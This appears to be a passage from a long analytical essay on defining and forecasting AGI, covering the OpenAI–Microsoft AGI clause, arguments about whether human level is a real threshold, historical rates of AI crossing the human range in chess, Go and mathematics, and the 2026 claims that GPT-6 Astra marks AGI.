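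The companies changed the procedure on 28 October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI it made. This dealt with Microsoft's main worry, that OpenAI could decide by itself. But Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that it was unclear how the panel would work or what definition it would use. Experts can apply a clear standard impartially, but if the standard is vague they have to choose one, and the losing side can dispute their choice.

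The October agreement also made less depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft could also pursue AGI itself, alone or with others.

OpenAI would still pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, and Transformer put that share at roughly 20%. If OpenAI's revenue were $50 billion a year, a dispute that delayed verification by a year would cost it about $10 billion, with no change in what its systems could do.

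In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it has been achieved remained the same. They amended the agreement again on 27 April. The announcement of the amendment by OpenAI (2026) does not mention AGI. The table compares the main terms the companies made public.

| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
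|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Excludes AGI | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights for Microsoft | Only before AGI | Until AGI | The licence is no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Only before AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

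OpenAI says the payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) takes this phrase to mean that the clause has ended, and notes that The Verge came to the same conclusion. They are probably right, since the terms that used to depend on AGI now depend on dates or have been removed, though the announcement does not explicitly say that the clause has ended.

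OpenAI seems to have lost interest in the term AGI more generally. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes principles Altman published the same month, which focus less on a future AGI and more on the present than the 2018 charter did.

Vague contract terms can work when courts have many earlier cases to guide them, as they do for "reasonable efforts", which many agreements require. AGI had no earlier cases, and the threshold would have been crossed only once, with very large sums at stake, so the two companies could not settle its meaning through smaller disputes first. They tried using a board, a profit figure and a panel, and finally removed the need to decide whether AGI had been reached.

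The drawback of fixed dates is that they stay the same whatever happens. If OpenAI built a system in 2028 that indisputably met its charter's definition, Microsoft would still keep its licence for another four years, and OpenAI would go on sharing its revenue until the end of 2030 unless it reached the cap first. In 2019, the clause was meant to prevent this.

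## Whether human level is a real threshold

OpenAI and Microsoft could replace a threshold with fixed dates because their contract only had to settle who owed what to whom. Forecasters cannot do the same, but their choice of definition hardly matters unless reaching human level sets off something new, such as an intelligence explosion. In that case, an error of a few years in the date could matter a great deal.

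### Why AI might not stay at the human level

In August 1962, B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. If so, nobody would have much reason to stop at the human level.

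Good gives no reason for the factor of two. Twice as much hardware might run two copies of the machine, or one copy at twice the speed, and neither would far surpass the cleverest person at everything.

Recent tests give a rough idea of what extra money buys. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten problems without human help. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness that uses Astra, solved nine for $1,888, about 50 times as much. These are the costs of running a system, while Good was thinking of the cost of building one, but they don't support his guess.

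Waiting one round helped far more than spending more money. In the previous round, ProofCouncil solved seven problems for $3,200. Astra alone has now matched that result for about a ninetieth of the price. The two rounds used different problems, so this comparison is only approximate. Still, if the price of a given ability falls this fast, AI could pass through the human level quickly even if Good's guess about cost was wrong.

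Yudkowsky pointed out in 2002 that people are probably not the most intelligent beings evolution could produce, just the first intelligent enough to build a scientific culture and wonder whether they are. An AI could also improve in ways that brains cannot, for instance by adding hardware or by having programmers redesign it. To reach human level and stay there, it would have to run out of all these options at the same point, which he thought too much of a coincidence.

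He also compared the speed of brain evolution with that of computing. Over about five million years, human ancestors gained a roughly sixfold increase in the capacity of the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows that much in under four years. He concluded that AI could remain well below or well above the human level, but not at it. Ben Goertzel took a similar view of the level itself, telling Musser in September 2026 that "The human level is an arbitrary point".

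The argument from coincidence works only if the limits on AI have nothing to do with people. Language models learn largely from text that people wrote, which is a good reason to expect their progress to slow near the human level. A model that predicted human writing perfectly would know only what people had written down or implied. But a single model learns from experts in every field, which no person can do. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, where a model can discover methods that appear in no text. Any slowdown near the human level is most likely in subjects where only human judgement can tell a good answer from a bad one.

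Human level can be an arbitrary point in a theory of intelligence and still matter in practice. Nothing special happens inside a system when it becomes slightly better than the median lawyer, but clients then have a reason to switch to it.

### A threshold of universality

Some thinkers believe that a real threshold lies close to the human level, and compare it to one in computing. A simple calculating machine can do only the sums it was built for. But once a machine has a fairly small set of basic operations, it can run any program, given enough time and memory. Computer scientists call such a machine universal. Adding more operations can make it faster, but does not let it compute anything it could not compute before.

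The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any mind could understand. A machine might think faster or remember more, but people with enough time and good enough tools could follow all its explanations. On this view, the human level is a real threshold, with no further threshold above it. Bostrom's quality superintelligence, which does intellectual work that people in practice cannot do, would then differ from human intelligence only in speed and memory.

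Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, uses "universality" slightly differently, to mean the level at which a program can improve itself without limit. He distinguishes this from the ability to build an equal. If people can create an AI as intelligent as themselves, that AI can presumably create another like itself, but it does not follow that either could create something better.

Hall, a computer scientist, starts with the case against universality:

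- Animals learn, but every species seems to have a ceiling. Chimpanzees will never build a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work on it. People also learn a great deal in childhood and then level off.
- Decades of attempts to build self-improving programs had failed. Even Eurisko, which came closest, ran out of steam.
- A learner needs some bias, meaning assumptions about what kinds of pattern to expect. Strong assumptions make it learn fast where they hold but restrict what it can learn, while a learner with weak assumptions is too slow for large problems.

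Most of this evidence concerns minds and programs that would be below the threshold, if there is one. Hall draws a comparison with manufacturing. No factory can build a complete copy of itself, so an engineer might conclude that nothing can, even though living cells do it all the time. Hall also cites evolution, which searches for useful designs much as Eurisko did. It went beyond single-celled life, although it might have been expected to stall there because each success enlarges the space of further possibilities. This suggests that some method exists for keeping the search manageable.

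He finds the scientific community the most convincing example. Individual scientists forget things, get set in their ways and die, but the community has kept learning and has replaced its basic assumptions several times. He infers that copies of a machine with human-level intelligence could form a community that learns without limit. This also answers the argument about bias, because members of a community can have many different biases, and at least one of those will suit the problem.

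Science is weaker evidence than Hall suggests. A few centuries of progress by a growing number of scientists can show that no limit is close, but cannot rule out a more distant one. Science is also only weak self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense, so it does not show that a system could keep redesigning its own mind.

Hall suggests that the average person may fall just short of universality, because a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140 and only about 1% of people become scientists or engineers. If so, speeding up an AI with an IQ of 100 might just get a lot of work done, while speeding up one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might start an exponential takeoff. His numbers are shaky, since only about one person in 260 has an IQ of 140 or more on the usual scale, and Hall notes that IQ tests do not measure the ability to innovate. But if he is even roughly right, the threshold lies inside the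 human range, so it matters whether a forecast is about AI passing the median adult or passing the best researchers.

Hall expected a slow takeoff because AI would first have to reach the level of research scientists and then form a community of them. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That was a bad guess, because programming turned out to be one of the things language models do best. A community may also form quickly, since a company with one capable model can run thousands of copies of it. But the copies would lack variety, because they share the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. Hall thought that science advances partly because an occasional maverick disagrees with everybody else.

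Even if universality exists, it allows unlimited time, so it has the same drawback for forecasters as Hassabis's standard for generality. In principle, a person with pencil and paper could play as well as a chess engine by working through every step of its calculations, but a single move could take longer than a lifetime.

### Chimpanzees, Christiano and Hanson

If there were a threshold, crossing it might change the world suddenly. The best-known argument for this compares people with chimpanzees:

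1. The two species separated only about five million years ago, and their brains have much the same basic design.
2. Their achievements are enormously different. Hall puts the number of chimpanzees at about 100,000, and calculates that human births could replace them all in about eight hours.
3. A fairly small change to a mind can therefore make an enormous practical difference.
4. Developers might make a change like that to an AI system without knowing in advance that it was the important one.

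Hall strengthens the third step with the Neanderthals, whose brains were about 10% larger than those of modern humans. Their technology stayed essentially the same for 100,000 years, and they disappeared within about 6,000 years of modern humans arriving in Europe. If this is right, brain size alone cannot explain human success. (He warns that what scientists knew about Neanderthals was changing quickly.)

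In a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds", the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed using the evolution of human brains to predict how AI will develop. He argued that for most of evolutionary history, a talent for technology did little to help animals leave more offspring, so there was almost no selection for it. This is partly why chimpanzees are bad at technology, and it meant that ability could rise sharply once selection began to favour it. AI companies, by contrast, try to make every version of a system more useful. Before anyone builds an AI that transforms research, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that people will already be using, so the world would change a good deal before the better system arrived.

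A possible exception is an invention that does nothing until its last part is in place. A bridge that is 95% complete carries no traffic. General intelligence might be like this, in which case the slightly worse system would be almost useless. Under Christiano's argument, such cases are possible but should be uncommon, because competing companies look hard for uses of partly finished technology. Language models have fit his pattern so far. People used GPT-4 widely despite its obvious gaps, and better models followed every few months.

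Even a "gradual" takeoff would be very fast by historical standards. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far above any rate the world economy has ever had. Forecasters who disagree about whether takeoff will be fast or slow in this sense could therefore both expect the fastest economic change in history.

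Steady improvement in a system can also produce a sudden improvement in results. In a 20-step job where any mistake ruins the outcome, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. Christiano can therefore be right that progress is gradual when measured by single steps, even if his opponents are right that systems suddenly become useful to employers who need finished jobs.

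Robin Hanson doubts that intelligence is a single thing that a system could suddenly get better at. In a 2011 blog post, he made fun of the idea by imagining a "betterness explosion". Everyone wants things to be better, but nobody expects a grand theory of betterness that would let one team improve everything at once. He thinks a capable mind is likewise a big collection of separate skills and tools that many people build piece by piece. If he is right, AI would pass people at one skill after another over a long time, not through a single breakthrough.

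Language models fit poorly with Hanson's view. The same kind of training improved translation, programming and legal work together, without a separate tool for each, which looks much more like progress in one general ability than he expected. But the improvement is somewhat uneven. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable's 167. The general component seems large, but which system is best at a given task still depends on the separate skills in Hanson's view.

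### If the line is vague

In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared reaching AGI to driving into the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The region has no sharp boundary, so a driver may be unable to say exactly when they entered it, but a driver in the middle of San Francisco has certainly arrived.

A boundary can be real without being exact, though people often assume otherwise. There is no exact moment at which a child becomes an adult, but a five-year-old is clearly a child. Similarly, it is pointless to argue over the week or month in which AI reaches human level, but it is still worth asking whether AI will pass through the whole boundary region by 2030 or by 2060.

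The AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The vagueness did no harm when researchers began using the term, because every system was far from all of those ideas, and "AGI" was a handy name for something much broader than a spam filter. By 2026, the best systems had passed some people's definitions and fallen well short of others', so listeners understood the term differently. Irving compares it to naming "the Bay Area" as a destination, which helps someone leaving Los Angeles but not someone already in San Jose. Toner still finds "superintelligence" useful because present systems are far enough from it.

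The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a stronger claim in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay in their newsletter. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a clear milestone for the Manhattan Project. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had exploded, and it affected the world immediately. They expect AGI to have neither property, for these reasons:

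1. No particular level of ability has special significance, so nobody will observe the moment of arrival.
2. An ability changes the economy only after people have built products, retrained staff and altered laws and organisations. With electricity and computers, this took decades.
3. What a system can do differs from the power that people give it. An AI might be able to plan excellent medical research, but people would not let it run large experiments on patients by itself.
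4. The effects of a system therefore depend on later choices, and people can recognise AGI by its effects only in retrospect.

The second reason is strong for jobs that depend on hospitals, courts or building sites, but much weaker for an AI company's internal work. The company can put a new model to work on its research the day training ends, without waiting for customers or regulators. If a threshold matters anywhere before the technology has spread, it probably matters for this internal work.

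Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI research can speed up without limit, because it needs data, computing power and, sometimes, slow interaction with the world. But they concede that they could be wrong, and that recursive self-improvement might then cause some discontinuities. They recommend early warning systems for it, and add that either AGI or recursive self-improvement could exist without the other. Their objection is therefore more to AGI as the milestone than to milestones in general.

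The third reason depends on people keeping the power to themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan expect business incentives and regulation to prevent companies from deploying AI without adequate oversight. That may well be true of self-driving cars, because crashes are public and expensive. It is less obvious for an agent that works faster when nobody checks it, because the user saves time while others may be harmed by its mistakes. As they say, ability does not automatically give an AI system power, but people will be more tempted to hand power to a more capable one.

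Narayanan and Kapoor later gave much more attention to self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will study its prospects, among other things. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think people and organisations will set the pace of change in society. In their example, even if AI finds new drugs much faster, clinical trials will still take years unless somebody works out how to speed them up too.

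Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. A forecaster who looked only at checkable tasks might therefore announce the crossover point too early. But reviewers reject plenty of human papers too, and results like these can go out of date within months, which is presumably why they plan to repeat the tests regularly.

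### How long AI took to cross the human range

These positions imply different rates of AI progress through the range between a human beginner and the best human. If human level is a natural resting place, progress should slow down there. If it sets off sudden change, progress should speed up. If it is an arbitrary point, progress should continue on the same trend.

Chess has the longest record. Players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A beginner is rated about 800, and the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the first program at beginner level in 1957. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match does not show that a program is stronger overall. AI Impacts therefore dates the end of the crossing to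 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902 and the best human rating was 2851. By that measure, programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to above the best human.

Over those years, programs gained an average of about 43 points a year. By July 2020, the best rating had reached 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year since 2006. A program with that rating would be expected to take about 98% of the points from Carlsen at his peak. Progress was almost equally fast below and above the human level. This comparison is rough, because the early ratings come from poor sources and programs mostly earn their ratings against other programs, but it doesn't suggest that progress stalled or sharply accelerated at the human level.

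This fits Goertzel's view well, but chess cannot test Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. That argument predicts acceleration only for skills that help design better machines, and playing better chess does not make a program better at writing chess programs.

AI's progress through the human range can be slow overall and very fast at the end, as it evidently was in Go. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs passed beginners by 1987 and the best humans in 2017, so the crossing took at least 30 years. In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. By October, a new version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. That is a gain of about 360 Elo points in five months, which took chess programs about eight years on average, though matches between versions of the same program can exaggerate the improvement.

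Programs moved through the range of human ability faster in recognising objects in photographs than in chess. AI Impacts (2020) found that they took only three years to go from untrained to trained human level on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. This was partly because that range is narrower than the one from a chess beginner to a world champion.

Mathematics has been the most surprising case. In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of new, unpublished problems, and leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. It later added a harder set called Tier 4. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of these problems by spending some weeks on research and turning the result into a question with a checkable answer. Epoch once warned on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model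 scored about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

| Skill | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner, by 1987 | Above the best human, 2017 | At least 30 years |
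| Image recognition on ImageNet | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |

The last row measures something different from the first two. A beginner would score zero on Tier 4, and many mathematicians would solve very little outside their own fields. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. A model that scored 5% in July 2025 was therefore already well inside the range of experts, and the 14 months cover only the upper part of the human range. Counting from 2023, when language models still made simple arithmetic mistakes, crossing that range took about three years, which is still far less than in chess.

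The test also changed in June 2026, when Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven. If the original answers to all 19 were wrong, even a perfect mathematician could not have scored more than 62% on the original 50 problems. Earlier scores are therefore too low by today's standard. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the old version, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on the corrected version. Some of the jump from 38% to 83% probably came from the corrections, but they could not account for the rise from 5% to 97.6%.

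More worryingly, the models may have seen the answers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems Epoch used for scoring, along with their solutions. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the ones Epoch had held back, the opposite of what we would expect if it had seen the answers. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem, said that Astra's solution was close to his own, whereas earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts.

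AI progress in mathematics shows no sign of pausing at expert level, and it seems to have been faster than in chess or Go. This is some evidence against the idea that progress stalls at human level. It is weaker evidence for sudden change, because the intermediate scores of 13% and 38% fit Christiano's prediction that slightly worse systems come first. But those scores came only a few months apart, so gradual progress can still be over before most people notice it.

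### One date or many

AI passed the best chess players in 2006 and the best Go players in 2017, and reached expert level in mathematics in the mid-2020s. No single year in that list marks when AI outperformed humans, and adding more skills would not produce one. A forecaster can still get a single date by choosing a rule. Under "the first skill", the date is very early, since calculators beat people at arithmetic long before Deep Blue. Under "most skills", it is when AI outperforms humans at more than half of the chosen skills. Under "every skill", it is when AI outperforms humans at the last remaining one.

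Toner explains why this seemed less of a problem when AI was weaker. If abilities had risen together, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, all these rules would have given nearly the same date. Real systems have uneven abilities, so the dates spread out. How far they spread depends on how uneven the abilities are and how fast they improve. A skill that lags 450 rating points behind another reaches the same level ten years later if progress is 45 points a year, roughly the rate in chess, but one year later if progress is ten times as fast. If progress were very fast, the choice of definition would therefore make little difference to a forecast.

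That only works if progress on the slow skills speeds up too. Some of them may depend on robots, or on experience that a company cannot generate by running more computers. Kapoor and colleagues also see a gap between checkable and open-ended tasks, which would keep the dates apart because progress has been fastest where software can check the answers.

Even within a single occupation, AI can reach human level at some tasks before others. Proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's job. In First Proof's October test, ProofCouncil proved nine of the ten results, but a third of its responses got negative average scores for how they were written. Reviewers thought that only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. Scores can also differ widely between sets of mathematics problems. Astra had almost perfect marks on Tier 4, but it solved only two, or 3%, of the 68 open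 problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), all posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The other four AIs tested solved none. Bloom had picked the problems for their difficulty and interest, the budget was $300 for each problem, and AI systems had already settled some famous conjectures by then, so the 3% reflects the selection and budget more than a ceiling on what AI could do.

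Toner proposes instead forecasting the specific events that people expect to change the world, such as fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as a person, or AI that could keep itself supplied with energy and chips. These could arrive in any order. AI research could become fully automated while robots still cleaned hotel rooms badly, and anyone scoring a forecast of AGI would then have to decide whether AGI had arrived.

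## The 2026 claims that general AI has arrived

In February 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in the journal *Nature* that AI already had human-level intelligence. In September, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia made similar claims about a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The academics defended a standard for human-level intelligence, while the executives had better evidence but did not name a test for it.

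### The argument in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, judge machines by the kind of evidence that people accept about one another. General intelligence, on their account, takes breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each. Johnson, who wrote about the argument for the university, describes three tiers of evidence:

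1. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues hold that the leading large language models (LLMs) already met the first two tiers. The group doesn't require the third, because hardly any people would meet it. Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the four as writing that "we are no longer alone in the space of general intelligence".

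They defend the standard by removing requirements that people do not meet either. In their view, inventing facts should not disqualify a model, since nobody is perfect or masters every subject, and people have false memories and biases. They argue that intelligence does not require movement, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They also set aside autonomy, speed and profitability, which they consider separate from intelligence.

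The tiers are ordered by what people find difficult, which is a weakness when judging machines. An olympiad medallist can also remember yesterday's conversation, so nobody would think to test that separately, but a machine may win the medal and forget the conversation. When Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5, it got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Chen and colleagues could answer that a mathematician with severe amnesia still has general intelligence, which seems right. But nobody would expect that mathematician to hold most jobs without help, so an employer or a forecaster could accept the argument and still not learn very much from it.

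### The replies

*Nature* published several responses, and others appeared elsewhere. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from discussing general intelligence to discussing AGI. The shift matters because many readers know AGI from OpenAI's charter, whose definition requires autonomy and better-than-human work. An argument that sets autonomy aside cannot show that a system meets that definition.

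*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the claim to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it consists of. Anyone who rejects functionalism can deny that the models think, but would still have to explain why a claim about ability needs a theory of mind. If "general intelligence" means being able to solve many kinds of problem, then solving them is direct evidence of it.

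In *AI and the human mind*, the pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes, because people built the models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. He thinks this mechanism explains the models' behaviour without any need for intelligence. In his view, establishing AGI would require showing behaviour that the mechanism could not fully account for.

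No machine could meet that condition, because everything a machine does follows from its mechanism. The condition would also imply that no person is intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely. People can know the principle a machine works on without knowing how it produced a particular answer. Bergen, one of the four academics, says that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

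Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, make the most detailed case against the argument. They think good results on particular tasks are not the same as the flexibility that "AGI" originally meant, since a model trained for a benchmark may do badly on slightly different problems in practice.

Their best evidence is an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The two often reached the same final ratings. But where the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings. This difference would not have appeared in a test made up only of clear cases.

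Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that behaviour is not enough and that one has to look at the underlying process. But they found the difference by looking at behaviour, in cases where the two processes gave different results, so the experiment supports making tests harder more than it supports abandoning them.

They also oversimplify the history of the term AGI. They treat economic definitions as a late attempt to weaken it, but Gubrud's 1997 paper, the first to use the term, was already about replacing people in industrial and military work. They also cite an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is weak evidence about what the models can do, since companies often take decades to reorganise around a new technology.

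### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), reporters asked Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, whether the model could mark the arrival of AGI. He replied, "I think it might be about this model", and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." He believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

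AGI Society quotes a firmer remark from Brockman: "For me personally, I do think we're there." It comes from Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which he gave before the launch. Earlier in the interview, he praised Turing for replacing the undefined word "intelligent" with something people could test. He agreed when the interviewer suggested that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled too.

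Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, takes Brockman to be making a historical claim, not reporting that Astra had passed a test. The first smartphone began the smartphone era although it lacked most features of later ones, and people might one day see Astra the same way. This is probably the fairest reading of "era", and it means that nothing Astra did in September could have disproved the claim.

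Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was blunter, writing on X on Sunday 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and congratulating OpenAI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that the rest of the post was about hardware, saying that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. An earlier version, which Huang deleted, put the number used for training at 300,000, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

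TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that this was Huang's second such announcement of the year. The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* mentions that earlier claim in a report on the launch of ARC-AGI-3, a test whose games even the best models could hardly play at the time. Huang evidently didn't think AGI required the ability to learn such games.

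AGI Society found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Both had a financial interest in the claim, since one sells the model and the other the chips. They may still be right, but their interest is a reason to check the claim against tests that other people wrote.

### The AGI Society's comparison

AGI Society, which is linked to the yearly AGI conference, published such a check on 10 September. The check starts from the position that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI, and compares Astra with many past proposals. These range from Turing's imitation game to tests of robots, video-game playing, scientific discovery and driving.

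Many of these tests had no result for Astra. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society could cite only earlier GPT models. Astra would very probably pass a five-minute imitation game, since GPT-4.5 did. Its result on the Lovelace Test is harder to infer from an older model, because a machine passes by creating something its designers cannot explain from its design, and that depends on the particular system.

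The clearest success was ARC-AGI-3. Astra also came close to the maximum on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. On practical work its scores were lower:

| Benchmark | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench, a test of office automation | 41.4% |

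Nobody had set a pass mark for AGI on these tests, so the scores are not strictly failures. The 41.4% on office automation also does not show that Astra is worse than people, who might fail many of the tasks too. The scores do show that an employer could not rely on Astra to complete all of this work. Speed improved more than accuracy did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a time of about 40 minutes for a typical OSWorld task, compared with 75 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%.

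According to an October article in EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's benchmark of professional tasks from a range of occupations. Such a result would bear directly on OpenAI's own definition of general AI. Without it, it remained unclear whether Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, even if only office work is counted.

The claim that a system is general covers its untested abilities as well as its tested ones. Gaps in testing therefore weaken the case that the matter is settled, even though they do not show that the system would fail.

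### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

AGI Society's list also includes a challenge that Gary Marcus wrote with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. They agreed on ten tasks at the end of 2024 and asked whether AI would manage at least eight by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about its plot, characters and motives.
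3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making up facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
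8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, again with little or no help.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same terms.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check.

Marcus referred to these tasks when he answered Huang. He had been fairly warm about Astra at first. In the version of his reaction that gleem copied to a physics forum in *On Progress Toward AGI*, he accepted that Astra seemed to be a real advance but said that no AI had yet done any of the ten tasks.

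A score of zero seems harsh. Astra learned dozens of unfamiliar games on ARC-AGI-3, which is close to the fourth task, although those games are much simpler than commercial ones. It also put a major new proof into checkable form, which accomplishes the tenth task in one case. But Marcus and Brundage ask for reliability across almost any game and arbitrary proofs, and neither result establishes that.

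*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, makes the opposite complaint, that several of the tasks describe superintelligence rather than AGI. Three of the ten do call for work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, so a system that did the other seven perfectly would still fall one short of passing. Almost no human could pass. The list is a good way to settle a bet because it was fixed years in advance, but it is a poor guide to when AI matches an ordinary person.

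Forrester's own standard for AGI is too low. Its first stage, "competent AGI", requires a system to act effectively only within a specific domain and under close supervision. A system that met this standard might have very little generality, and generality is what distinguishes AGI from a chess engine.

### Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, called the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort.

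| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
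| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra's worst result with the adapter was better than its best result without it. Extra reasoning made a large difference in the standard harness but almost none with the adapter. This suggests that the games were well within Astra's ability, and that in the standard harness it kept losing track of what it had worked out.

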